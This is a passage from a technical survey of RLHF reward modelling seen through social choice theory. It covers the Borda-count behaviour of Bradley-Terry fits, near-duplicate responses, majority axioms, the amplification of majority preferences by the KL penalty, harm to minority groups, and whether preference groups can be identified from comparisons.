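In the example with A, B and C, dropping C from the dataset makes A the winner, even though C would not have won and no annotator changed her mind. Only the comparison between A and B remains, and A wins it 60% to 40%, so the fitted gap is 0.41 in A's favor.

The number of comparisons per pair also matters, which is why the theorem assumes that all pairs are equally common. Suppose the dataset contains $k$ comparisons of A with B for every comparison of either with C. By the same equations, A and B tie at $k=2$, and A wins for any larger $k$. A developer who chooses which pairs to send to annotators therefore partly determines which response wins, probably without knowing it.

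Voting theorists would call B and C clones, because no voter ranks another option between them. They have long known that adding clones can change the result of a Borda count. Procaccia and colleagues study the form of this problem most likely in RLHF, where two responses are so similar that people choose between them almost at random. Suppose we add paraphrases of A to the original three responses. Each paraphrase adds 0.5 to A's total, because A ties with it, and 0.4 to B's, because B loses to it. A starts out behind B by 1.2 to 1.4, but after three paraphrases it leads by 2.7 to 2.6. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard fit is not robust to such additions, because one extra response can move the scores by a fixed amount, however closely it resembles a response already in the dataset.

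To limit the influence of near-duplicates, Procaccia and colleagues give less weight to responses that have close neighbors. They represent each response as a point in a feature space, for example by using a language model's embedding of its text. A response's weight is the fraction of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response in the dataset, and each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights. In their illustration, three responses sit at corners of a square, and the one at the top right has a weight of 0.375. A near-duplicate placed just to its left takes most of that weight, but the two together have 0.42, only slightly more than the single response had. Procaccia and colleagues prove that near-duplicates no longer change the weighted fit by much, under the assumption that similar responses have similar utilities for each person.

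Procaccia and colleagues tested both methods on the request "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and also played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard fit, romance had the highest average reward, but after near-duplicates were added to the dataset, art did. The rewards hardly changed with the weighted fit. The test used one prompt and simulated annotators, and they say it doesn't show how common the problem is. Their theory also requires many comparisons of every pair, whereas in practice most responses appear in only one comparison. They suggest grouping similar responses and treating each group as a single option, though near-duplicate groups could then cause the same problem.

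The problem may be common, because Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that the responses models ordinarily write lean secular and self-expressive. In a dataset built from these responses, a response's score mostly reflects how often people prefer it to other secular, self-expressive ones. A developer who collected candidates from a wider range of models could get different scores for the same responses, even with the same annotators.

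### When the order does follow average utility

Siththaranjan and colleagues also identify a kind of disagreement that the standard fit can treat as noise without harming the ranking. Each person's utility for a response can be written as the population average for that response plus a personal deviation. If the deviations for different responses are independent draws from one distribution, and small differences between them are possible in either direction, the fit ranks responses by average utility. Because the deviations follow the same distribution for every response, a response with a higher average has better odds against any rival than a response with a lower average. Thurstone's model with equal, independent Gaussian errors meets these conditions.

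Stable differences of taste usually violate the conditions. A person who likes one brief response more than most people do will probably like other brief responses more too, so her deviations are not independent. The deviations also have different distributions for different responses. In the college example, if we set everybody's utility for the response without grant information to 0, the response with the information has an average utility of 1.2, with deviations of −2.2 for the 80% and +8.8 for the 20%, while the response without it has no deviations. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the fit may still get the order right even when they are violated.

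A Bradley-Terry fit can rank responses differently from their average utility even when a majority prefers the response with the higher average in every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three responses. Response A has utility 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest. Response B has utility 3 for 90% of people and 1 for the other 10%, all of whom get 0 from A. Response C has utility 2 for everybody. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2, and a majority prefers A to B, A to C, and B to C. The fit still ranks B first, because B beats C 90% of the time and A beats C only 60% of the time.

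A formula from the same paper helps to explain why strong preferences count for so little. If $u_i(a)$ is person $i$'s utility for response $a$, then

$$\mathrm{BC}(a)=\mathbb{E}_i\big[F_i(u_i(a))\big],$$

where $F_i(u)$ is the fraction of responses in the dataset that person $i$ values less than $u$, with ties counted as half. The Borda count converts each person's utilities into percentiles and averages those. A student's favorite response gets nearly the maximum from her, whether she slightly prefers it or her education depends on it. On the other hand, a trivial difference in utility between two responses can count for a lot if many others fall in between. If a person's utilities follow a bell curve, the percentile rises steeply in the middle and flattens at both ends, so the fit underweights what she loves or hates relative to what she barely cares about.

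### Annotators can gain by misreporting

Percentiles also give annotators a reason to lie. In the earlier example, 60% of annotators rank A, B, C, but B wins with a total of 1.4 to A's 1.2. If they all claim to prefer C to B, B beats C only 40% of the time. B's total then falls to 0.8, C's rises to 1.0, and A, their first choice, wins. Slightly more than a third of them could achieve this by lying, because B leads A by 0.2 and each percentage point of annotators who switch lowers B's total by 0.01.

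Siththaranjan and colleagues cite the philosopher Michael Dummett's 1998 work on the Borda count for the general point that voters can gain by misreporting their preferences, but they report no case of annotators doing this. It seems unlikely among paid contractors, who see a few responses at a time, don't know how others will vote, and may never use the model. It seems more plausible when a company trains on ratings from its own users and an organized group of them cares about the result. Replacing the Borda count with another deterministic voting rule would not remove the problem, because by the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem any such rule with three or more possible winners is open to misreporting unless one voter decides the outcome.

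### The dispute over majorities

Social choice theory, the study of how groups combine individual preferences, evaluates voting rules by axioms, or properties a good rule should have. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) applies two of them to reward models. Pareto optimality requires the reward model to rank one response above another if everybody prefers the first to the second. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority's verdicts on all pairs form a ranking, and the reward model can express that ranking, the model learns it. In the example with A, B and C, majorities rank A above B and both above C, so the fitted order B, A, C violates pairwise majority consistency.

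Ge and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry fit can break both axioms if the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, even when annotators give complete rankings and every pair counts equally. The failure of Pareto optimality is the surprising one, and a version of their construction shows how it happens. Suppose responses differ only in length and warmth. A 60% majority loves warmth and slightly likes length, while the other 40% dislike length and don't care about warmth. The dataset contains a long warm response, a medium-length warm one and a short cold one. The majority ranks them in that order, and the minority in reverse.

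The medium response wins exactly half of its comparisons overall, so its fitted score must be halfway between the other two. Length alone produces that pattern, so the fit gives length a weight of about 0.27 and warmth a weight of 0. Everyone prefers a response that is very slightly shorter and very slightly warmer than the short cold one, the minority because it is shorter and the majority because it is warmer, yet the reward model scores it lower. Ge and colleagues add near-copies of all three original responses to the dataset, including this one, but the problem remains because the two short responses are so alike that a unanimous preference between them hardly affects the weights.

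How much this matters for language models depends on how far the linear assumption applies. Ge and colleagues defend it by pointing out that the last layer of a reward model is a weighted sum of features from the layers below. But training usually adjusts those layers too, and they compute far more than two features. If the reward function can give each response any score, Pareto optimality holds. When everyone ranks response A above response B, A beats every third response at least as often as B does, so A has a higher Borda count. A reward model therefore risks overriding a unanimous preference only to the extent that it cannot distinguish the responses finely enough. More flexibility would not fix the failure to follow majorities, which comes from the loss itself.

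As an alternative, Ge and colleagues adapt a voting rule called Copeland, which ranks each option by how many others it beats by majority. Their version fills the ranking from the top, choosing for each position the response with the highest Copeland score that the features allow there. It never goes against a unanimous preference. They prove that it satisfies both axioms, but the work is theoretical and they do not claim that the rule trains better models.

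Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that RLHF works well because the usual data prevent it from violating these basic axioms. Assuming that exactly one annotator compares each pair of responses to a prompt, they prove that the fit satisfies both pairwise majority consistency and Condorcet consistency, which requires that a response that beats every other by majority be ranked first.

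The result follows from the Borda theorem. With one verdict per pair, every share $p(a,c)$ is either 0 or 1, so a response's Borda count is the number of comparisons it wins, which is also its Copeland score. A response that wins all its comparisons therefore comes first. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports both the Borda result and the single-annotator result. The two are compatible, and the disagreement is about which of them describes real training.

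The assumption about labelling is fairly realistic. It fits most of the InstructGPT data, though not MultiPref or HelpSteer2.

When only one annotator judges each pair, the majority in the data is just that annotator's choice. Suppose 60% of the population ranks the responses A, B, C and 40% ranks them B, C, A, and a different random annotator judges each pair. A wins both of its comparisons $0.6\times 0.6=36\%$ of the time. B wins both of its comparisons 40% of the time, and in the other 24% of cases the three verdicts form a cycle with no winner. The fit satisfies Xiao and colleagues' axioms every time, but it puts A first for only 36% of prompts, although 60% of the population likes A best. If one annotator ranks all three responses, as in InstructGPT, the fit copies that annotator's ranking and puts A first 60% of the time.

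The theorem also treats each prompt separately, but a reward model is useful only because it generalizes across prompts. Suppose there are thousands of similar prompts, each with its own versions of A, B and C and one verdict per pair. A network that recognizes the three types of response, but can't tell which annotator judged which prompt, is trained on the same averages as before (60%, 60% and 100%) and will again rank B first. It could follow the verdicts on every prompt only by memorizing them, which is the overfitting that developers try to prevent. So the better a reward model generalizes, the less the single-annotator result applies to it. Neither the axioms paper nor the reply measures where real reward models fall between memorizing verdicts and following the Borda count, but this simple argument suggests that they are closer to the Borda count.

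Xiao and colleagues do not rely heavily on the assumption. They call RLHF's agreement with the majority axioms "largely incidental", a by-product of limited budgets. For developers who collect several judgments per pair, they recommend taking a majority vote on each pair and training the reward model only on the winners. With unrestricted scores and complete rankings, the fitted model then follows the Copeland rule, which satisfies Pareto optimality as well as the majority axioms. A would win two majority votes, B one and C none, so A would come first.

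Besides requiring extra annotators, the majority vote erases the difference between a 51% majority and a unanimous one, so the training data no longer show which pairs people disagree on. The axioms also don't fully determine what to do when majorities form a cycle. Xiao and colleagues cite a result that with as few as three annotators, a cycle somewhere among the responses becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. That result assumes randomly generated preferences, but people who share some tastes should produce fewer cycles.

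*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) argues that differences between elections and RLHF affect how the classic theorems apply. The choice of axioms needs similar care, because the standard fit gives the majority too little influence in the example with A, B and C and too much in the college example. Switching to majority votes would fix the first problem but would not help the low-income students, because most users would still vote against showing them the grant.

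## What happens to minority groups when a model is trained on the averaged reward?

A reward model trained on a divided population retains some information about the minority's preferences, because a 60:40 split produces a smaller score gap between two responses than unanimous agreement does. Much of that information can be lost when developers then train the policy to score well. Producing the higher-scoring response more often raises the policy's average score, however small the gap, and only the penalty for diverging from the reference policy limits this shift.

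### Small majorities become near-certainties

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer response $y_1$ to $y_2$. The reward model learns a gap of $\log(0.6/0.4)\approx 0.405$. If the reference policy produces the two responses equally often, the exact solution of the penalised objective gives them odds of

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}=\exp\!\Big(\frac{0.405}{\beta}\Big)=\Big(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\Big)^{1/\beta}.$$

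At $\beta=1$ the odds are 1.5 to 1, so the policy gives the majority's choice 60% of the time. At $\beta=0.1$ the odds are about 58 to 1, and the policy gives the majority's choice 98.3% of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves the general rule that, for two responses, the policy multiplies each response's reference probability by $p^{1/\beta}$, where $p$ is the share of people who prefer it. The paper reports that developers typically set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the shares to between the 10th and the 100th power. The table shows how often the trained policy would give the majority's choice.

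| Split among annotators | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51:49 | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60:40 | 60% | 98.3% | over 99.9999% |
| 80:20 | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

In the college-application chatbot example, the reward model learned a gap of 0.34 in favor of leaving out the Pell Grant. At $\beta=0.1$, the chatbot would mention the grant in only about 3% of responses, even though mentioning it has the higher average utility.

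Whether sharpening harms anyone depends on what caused the split. If people barely care which of two synonyms a sentence uses, a policy that always picks the same one makes the text duller but harms nobody. If the 40% chose by mistake, sharpening helps because it filters out errors, much as a majority vote would. Slocum and colleagues make this point about Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, where raters disagree 37% of the time, probably in large part because of noise. The minority loses something only if it really wants the other response. The learned gap is the same in all these cases, so the policy changes in the same way.

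Sharpening is defensible even when the disagreement is real. A policy that always gives the majority's choice satisfies 60% of users, while one that samples in proportion to the split satisfies only $0.6\times0.6+0.4\times0.4=52\%$. This defense works best when different people are in the minority on different prompts, since everyone then gets the response they prefer about 60% of the time. But if preferences are so stable that the same 40% of people are always outvoted, a policy trained at $\beta=0.1$ gives them what they want only 1.7% of the time.

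### Preference collapse and the reference policy

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which the policy virtually disregards minority preferences. They show that it can happen even with a perfect reward model and $\beta=1$, because the reference policy has preferences of its own. Taking logarithms of the exact solution separates the two influences:

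$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}+\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}.$$

Suppose people still prefer $y_1$ by 60:40, but the reference policy produces it only 10% of the time. At $\beta=1$, the trained policy produces $y_1$ 14% of the time, so the majority's preference is underrepresented. At $\beta=0.1$, the reward gap outweighs the reference policy and $y_1$ appears about 86% of the time, so neither value reproduces the 60:40 split.

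Xiao and colleagues tested how lopsided reference policies are in practice by sampling pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and comparing their probabilities. In most pairs, one response was overwhelmingly more probable than the other, whereas the reward model's predictions were spread much more evenly. They suspect that length is part of the reason. A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for each token (a word or piece of a word), so ten extra tokens with a probability of one half each make a response about 1,000 times less probable.

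But this test compares two exact wordings, and users mostly care about kinds of response. A policy could give brief and detailed answers equally often, even if any particular brief answer was millions of times more probable than any particular detailed one, because there are far more ways to write a detailed answer. A large difference in probability between two responses therefore doesn't show that a style or viewpoint has disappeared. Raheja and Pochhi credit Xiao and colleagues with showing that collapse disproportionately affects underrepresented groups, but Xiao and colleagues' experiments did not divide people into groups.

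Researchers also disagree about the main cause of lost diversity, though their explanations are compatible. Slocum and colleagues attribute it to the KL penalty, while *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the goal of maximizing expected reward. Without the penalty, the policy that maximizes expected reward always gives the highest-scoring response, even if it leads by only 51% to 49%, so only the penalty preserves any diversity. But the penalty's strength, $\beta$, controls both how varied the responses are and how closely they follow the reference policy. Lowering $\beta$ to let the policy move away from its starting point therefore also makes its responses more uniform.

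### Replacing the penalty

Xiao and colleagues looked for a different term $R(\pi)$ to add to the reward, one that would make the policy match the reward model's preferences, with $\pi(y\mid x)$ proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$. For two responses, this means giving each as often as people prefer it. Consider one prompt whose possible responses have scores $r_i$ and probabilities $\pi_i$. Maximizing $\sum_i\pi_i\,(r_i+R(\pi_i))$, with the probabilities adding up to one, requires

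$$r_i+R(\pi_i)+\pi_iR'(\pi_i)=\text{constant}.$$

A matching policy has $r_i=\log\pi_i+\text{constant}$. Substituting this gives a differential equation for $R$, with the solution

$$R(\pi)=-\log\pi+C_1+\frac{C_2}{\pi}.$$

The terms with $C_1$ and $C_2$ add the same total for every policy, so they don't affect the optimum. That leaves $-\log\pi$, whose average is the policy's entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability. The new objective is reward plus entropy, with no reference policy.

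A policy that matches the reward model may still not match the population. In the earlier example, the fitted scores for responses A, B and C were about 1.24, 1.55 and 0. A policy matching those scores would give A 38% of the time, B 51% and C 11%, although 60% of annotators like A best and nobody likes C best. Standard training at $\beta=0.1$, from a reference policy that treats the three equally, would give B about 95% of the time, although only 40% of annotators like B best, because it amplifies B's lead in the reward scores.

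When Xiao and colleagues trained the small language model OPT-1.3B with the entropy term, it stopped writing natural sentences. Its perplexity, which is lower for fluent text, was 2,344, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF. They suggest that the objective spread probability over the enormous number of meaningless strings. So they switched to a conditional version, which applies the entropy term only to responses that are reasonably probable under the reference policy and keeps a KL-style penalty for the rest.

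This version produced readable text and reduced the mismatch between policy and reward model from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. The mismatch is a KL divergence computed on pairs of responses, so it doesn't measure whether the model served people better. The Llama model's outputs also became less diverse, with entropy, the paper's measure of diversity, falling from 1.05 to 0.79.

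Slocum and colleagues kept the reference policy but split the KL penalty into two terms with separate weights. In their method, Soft Preference Learning, $\alpha$ is the weight on entropy and $\beta$ the weight on staying close to the reference policy. The optimal policy for two responses is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\beta/\alpha}\,p(y)^{1/\alpha}.$$

Setting $\alpha=\beta$ gives standard RLHF. In the earlier example, the reference policy produces the majority's choice only 10% of the time. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the trained policy would produce it 55% of the time, close to its 60% support.

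Slocum and colleagues tested the method by training Mistral-7B on HH-RLHF. It made the model's writing more varied with less loss of quality than the usual approach of raising the sampling temperature, which flattens the probabilities for each token. The results were best with $\alpha$ between the standard setting and 1, and quality began to fall as $\alpha$ rose further, possibly because the data is noisy and a policy that reproduces annotators' choices in proportion also reproduces their mistakes.

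### The MaxMin-RLHF theorem

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, tried to prove how much a group must lose when developers train one policy on one reward. They divide the population into groups, with group $u$ supplying a share $\eta(u)$ of the comparisons. Let $p_u(z)$ be the fraction of group $u$ that gives verdict $z$ on a pair of responses. The paper defines the diversity between two groups as the total variation distance between their preferences:

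$$\text{Diversity}(i,j)=\tfrac12\sum_z\big|p_i(z)-p_j(z)\big|.$$

For a single pair, the diversity is the difference between the shares of each group that prefer the first response. If 90% of one group and 30% of another prefer it, the diversity is 0.6.

The theorem assumes that a response's reward is a weighted sum of its features, whose vector has length at most $D$. Let $\phi^*$ be the weights that fit the pooled data and $\phi_u^*$ the weights that fit group $u$ alone. The reward-mismatch lemma puts a lower limit on the distance between them:

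$$\|\phi^*-\phi_u^*\|\;\ge\;\frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta(u))}{4D},\qquad \epsilon=\text{Diversity}(u,j)-\max_{k\neq u}\text{Diversity}(k,j).$$

Here $j$ is some other group, and $\epsilon$ measures how much farther $u$ is from $j$ than any third group is. If there are only two groups, $\epsilon$ is the diversity between them.

The proof first shows that the pooled preferences differ from those of group $u$ by at least $\epsilon(1-\eta(u))$. Bradley-Terry probabilities change by at most $4D$ per unit change in the weights, so a large difference in preferences requires a large difference in weights. In the example with shares of 90% and 30%, suppose the first group supplies 80% of the data. The pooled share is then $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.3=78\%$, which is 12 points from the majority's share and 48 points from the minority's. These differences equal $\epsilon(1-\eta(u))$ for the two groups.

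According to the published paper, two other researchers found a bug in an earlier version's proof of this lemma. The corrected lemma covers fewer groups than the word "minority" might suggest. It requires $\epsilon$ to be positive, so $u$ must be the group farthest from some other group. In the proof, "minority" means the most distant group, whatever its size, and the lemma gives no guarantee about a small group whose views lie between two others.

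The theorem then turns from rewards to policies. Let $F_u(\pi)$ be a policy's average reward according to group $u$, minus the usual KL penalty. The alignment gap is the difference between the best policy for that group, $\pi_u^*$, and the policy that RLHF produces from the pooled reward:

$$\text{Align-Gap}=F_u(\pi_u^*)-F_u(\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}})\;\ge\;\frac{\lambda_\psi}{64\,\beta^2L_\pi}\cdot\frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta(u))}{D^2}.$$

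$\lambda_\psi$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the feature matrix. It is zero if some change of weights leaves every score the same. $L_\pi$ equals $1/c$, where $c$ is the smallest probability that the policy assigns to any response.

The proof does not quite support this formula. It squares the lemma's bound but leaves $\epsilon(1-\eta(u))$ unsquared, which makes the result too strong because that quantity is less than 1. It also uses 1 where the curvature of the objective should be $\beta$, so the formula does not reliably show how the gap depends on $\beta$. Even as printed, the bound is tiny for a language model, because a 100-token response with an average token probability of one half has a probability of about $10^{-30}$, and the bound shrinks in proportion to that probability.

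The exact solution from the first section gives the gap without any bound. Substituting it into $F_u$ yields

$$\text{Align-Gap}=\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}}\,\|\,\pi_u^*\big).$$

With the same two groups and a reference policy that gives both responses equally often, the gap at $\beta=1$ is 0.06 for the majority and 0.49 for the minority. At $\beta=0.1$, it is practically zero for the majority and 0.85 for the minority, which is the full difference between the two responses on the minority's scale. The majority loses almost nothing because its own best policy would give the same response almost every time.

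In this formula, a group's gap is zero only if the shared policy is identical to the one made for that group alone. So if two groups have different ideal policies, any shared policy leaves at least one of them with a gap. This includes the policy that Chakraborty and colleagues propose, which maximizes the reward of the worst-off group. The "impossibility" results from giving everybody the same policy. The theorem doesn't show that the averaged reward is at fault, because that would require comparing the policy it produces with other shared policies.

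### Experiments with simulated groups

One experiment in *MaxMin-RLHF* is better evidence against averaging, because its two groups wanted compatible things. Chakraborty and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write film reviews from preference data in which 80% of the comparisons favored the more positive text and 20% favored the shorter one. A review can be both positive and short, but after RLHF with a single reward model, the reviews were very positive and longer than the minority wanted.

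Averaging alone does not explain this result. Between two equally positive reviews, the majority should split evenly while the minority picks the shorter one, so about 60% of choices would favor brevity. This gives the same reward gap as before, 0.405, which a fully trained policy at $\beta=0.1$ would amplify into a strong preference for short text. Brevity must have lost influence for another reason, perhaps because the reward model learned it poorly or because training increased the reward more easily through sentiment. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

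A second experiment tested reward models directly. GPT-4 simulated two groups of annotators, one instructed to prefer responses that an elementary school student could easily understand and the other to prefer responses that only a PhD student in the field could understand. Chakraborty and colleagues varied the number of users in each group and measured how often a single reward model predicted each group's choices. The last column, which is not in the paper, weights the two accuracies by the groups' sizes in the training data.

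| Majority to minority | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Accuracy weighted by group size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.648 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.685 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.689 |

As the mixture went from 1:1 to 10:1, accuracy fell by 28 percentage points for the minority and rose by only 5 for the majority. Most of the minority's loss occurred by 2:1, where the reward model did slightly worse than guessing on the minority's preferences. A developer who tested only on data with the same mixture as the training set could easily miss this, because the weighted accuracy is almost the same at 10:1 as at 1:1.

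The 1:1 row also shows that the two groups agreed on some pairs. If they had disagreed on every pair, each correct prediction for one group would have been wrong for the other, and the two accuracies would have added up to 1. They add up to 1.372, so if both groups judged the same pairs, they agreed on at least 37% of them, presumably because some responses were better for any reader.

These groups were simulated, and every member of a group followed the same one-line instruction. Members of real groups differ much more from one another, as the PRISM and Community Alignment data show, and they often agree with outsiders. The experiment is good evidence that a single reward model favors the larger group's preferences when two groups conflict in a consistent way, but it doesn't measure how often that happens among real annotators.

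### Does training narrow the opinions a model expresses?

Surveys can be used to compare models with real people. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Santurkar and colleagues, which found that language models often put over 99% of their probability on the dominant opinion. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) cites a 2023 study by Wang and colleagues, which found that models trained with RLHF and the usual KL penalty can express a limited range of political views. These results fit the theory of sharpening, but a trained model's opinions also reflect its pretraining data, demonstrations and developer's rules.

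In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) isolated the effect of preference training with a controlled experiment. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. They fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 toward one value in each of six such pairs, and tested them throughout training.

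With supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all the held-out questions. DPO and RLHF also made the models choose that side increasingly often. The shift extended to topics the training questions had not covered and to free-form answers. It occurred for both sides of all six dimensions, even where a model had initially leaned the other way.

The models also became harder to steer. Before training, they could usually answer from either side when told to. As training went on, they more often gave the trained side's answer even when the prompt asked for the opposite one. In DPO and RLHF, weakening the penalty for moving away from the starting model (a smaller $\beta$ in the notation used here) made the problem worse for the same number of training steps. The decline came later in free-form answers, so for a while some models could still argue for a view in their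 own words after they had stopped choosing it from a list.

A narrow default does little harm to minority users if they can ask for something else. A vegan who gets a meat recipe, for example, can say that she is vegan. That remedy becomes less reliable if training also weakens the model's response to such requests. Dierking and colleagues found that when steering models toward a requested view failed, the models mostly could not identify which answer matched that view. Refusals explained only a small share of failures. Further training on identifying the matching answer restored much of the lost steerability while mostly preserving the default, so the narrow default and the loss of steerability seem at least partly separable.

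They deliberately made their training data one-sided, with one answer always preferred in the standard setup. They say the experiment does not characterize deployed models, whose training combines many objectives. The experiment shows what strong pressure toward one view can do, but not how much pressure a 60:40 split among real annotators would create.

Excess sharpness probably explains only part of the mismatch between models and people. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, compared Llama-3.2 1B Instruct with Americans' answers to Pew Research Center surveys. The average distance between the model's distribution of answers and the public's was 0.22, on a measure that accounts for how far apart the answers are. Rescaling all the model's distributions with the single best temperature reduced this to 0.17. Even choosing the best temperature for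 each question, using the true survey results, left a distance of 0.11, because temperature can't change which answer the model ranks first. Fine-tuning the model on the share of people who chose each answer gave a distance of 0.13 on unseen questions. This is one very small model, and Jo did not test it before and after preference training, but the result suggests that flattening a model's answer distributions would not be enough to make them representative.

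Matching the whole population would not guarantee that each group is well represented either. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical example with two equally large groups, in which 80% of one and 20% of the other prefer option A. A model that reverses these figures when it answers for each group still matches the overall 50%. To tell whether preference training has hurt a group, researchers need to compare the model's answers before and after training with the group's own answers. They also need enough respondents from the group, since estimates for small groups are uncertain.

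## Can groups be recovered from comparisons alone?

To check how well a model serves a group, a developer has to know which annotators belong to it. Demographic labels are a poor guide, and few datasets record directly whether someone likes brief answers or religious ones. A developer might therefore try to infer the groups from the comparisons. Whether this is possible depends mostly on whether the data link several judgments to the same person.

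### Opposite groups look like indifference

As the earlier example of detailed and concise responses showed, two equal groups with exactly opposite rewards split every pair evenly, just as a population of indifferent people does, so no number of anonymous comparisons can distinguish the two populations.

The groups don't have to be equal in size. If members of one group prefer a response with probability $\sigma(\Delta)$, members of the other do so with probability $1-\sigma(\Delta)$. Two people with opposite rewards contribute the same shares as two people who flip coins, so if a minority $m$ of the population has the opposite reward to everyone else, we get

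$$(1-m)\,\sigma(\Delta)+m\,\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)=(1-2m)\,\sigma(\Delta)+2m\cdot\tfrac12.$$

The right side describes a population with shared preferences that answers at random a fraction $2m$ of the time. In their work on Atari games and robots, Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers were random. Their formula would fit equally well if 5% of people wanted the opposite of what the rest wanted, and anonymous comparisons couldn't have shown which was true.

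Now suppose each annotator judges two pairs, each with a detailed response and a brief one. Members of one group pick the detailed response 90% of the time, and members of the other, equally large group pick it 10% of the time.

| The same person's two choices | Two opposed groups | Everybody indifferent |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed, detailed | 41% | 25% |
| Detailed, brief | 9% | 25% |
| Brief, detailed | 9% | 25% |
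| Brief, brief | 41% | 25% |

The 41% is the average of $0.9^2$ and $0.1^2$. Each pair still splits 50:50, but 82% of people make matching choices, compared with 50% if everyone were indifferent. A sample of 20 annotators would usually reveal the difference, because indifferent people would produce 16 or more matches less than 1% of the time.

Two judgments per person can show that people differ in a stable way, but not how many groups there are. If 32% of people always chose the detailed response, 32% always chose the brief one and 36% were indifferent, the table would be the same as for the two opposed groups. A third judgment wouldn't help in this case. With a fourth, 5% of people would split their choices two and two if there were two groups, and 13.5% if there were three.

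### What anonymous comparisons can identify

Statisticians describe such populations with a Bradley-Terry mixture. Each of $K$ groups has its own reward function $r_k$ and makes up a share $w_k$ of the population, so

$$P(a\succ c)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\,\sigma\big(r_k(a)-r_k(c)\big).$$

The mixture is identifiable if unlimited data would uniquely determine the groups' rewards and sizes, ignoring the order in which we list the groups and any constant added to all of a group's rewards. Fang and colleagues distinguish strict identifiability, which allows no exceptions, from generic identifiability, which allows exceptions that take up no volume in the space of possible mixtures, as a line takes up no area in a plane.

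According to Fang and colleagues, Zhao and Xia proved in 2019 that Bradley-Terry mixtures are not strictly identifiable, using an explicit counterexample. The opposed groups above also show this. But Fang and colleagues report that Zhang and colleagues showed in 2022 that a mixture of two groups is generically identifiable if the data cover every pair among at least five responses. Exactly opposite groups are among the exceptions, because any small change to one group's rewards would stop them from being exact opposites.

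The proof uses algebraic geometry, but simple counting shows why fewer than five responses can't be enough. Four responses form six pairs, which give six observed shares, but two groups have seven unknowns, namely three free scores each and one free group size. Five responses give 10 shares for nine unknowns. The same count implies that $K$ groups need at least $2K+1$ responses to one prompt, though it doesn't guarantee that this many would suffice.

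Generic identifiability also does not establish how much data a developer would need. Suppose 55% of people prefer A to B and B to C with a probability of 90% each, and the other 45% have the opposite rewards. A beats B 54% of the time, B beats C 54% of the time, and A beats C 54.9% of the time. A single Bradley-Terry reward that matched the first two percentages would predict 57.9% for the third. By a rough calculation, a developer would need about 3,000 comparisons of each pair for this discrepancy to reach twice its standard error. Even then, random answers would explain the discrepancy as well as two opposed groups would.

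Preference datasets contain far fewer than 3,000 judgments per pair. A reward model could partly make up for this by pooling similar prompts, but pooling adds assumptions the theorem doesn't cover. The evidence for groups also consists of small departures from the shares that one logistic curve predicts. If individuals don't follow that curve exactly, a method that looks for groups may find them in a population that has none.

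### Rankings link several comparisons

When one person ranks three responses, the data contain three comparisons known to be from the same person. The standard model for rankings is Plackett-Luce, which extends Bradley-Terry. In this model, a person picks response $y$ as the best with probability proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$, then picks the best of the remaining responses in the same way, and so on.

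Suppose two equally large groups have opposite rewards, and one group prefers A to B and B to C with a probability of 90% each. Every pair splits 50:50 overall, but the conflict is visible in full rankings of all three. The orders A, B, C and C, B, A each appear 40% of the time, compared with 17% if everybody were indifferent, and B comes first in only 10% of rankings, compared with 33%. If the developer breaks the rankings into pairs and sums the loss over them, as Ouyang and colleagues did, the reward model is trained only on the even splits.

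Rankings can also identify more groups. Fang and colleagues cite 2016 results by Zhao and colleagues for the case where each person ranks all $n$ responses. A Plackett-Luce mixture is not strictly identifiable if it has $(n+1)/2$ or more groups. But for six or more responses, it is generically identifiable, meaning identifiable outside special cases, with up to $\lfloor (n-2)/2\rfloor!$ groups. With nine responses, the most that InstructGPT's contractors ranked at once, five groups can produce ambiguous data in special cases, but up to six are identifiable otherwise. By the counting argument, anonymous pairs drawn from the same nine responses could identify at most four groups. To use the ranking result, a developer would need many people to rank the same nine responses, but InstructGPT mostly had one contractor per prompt.

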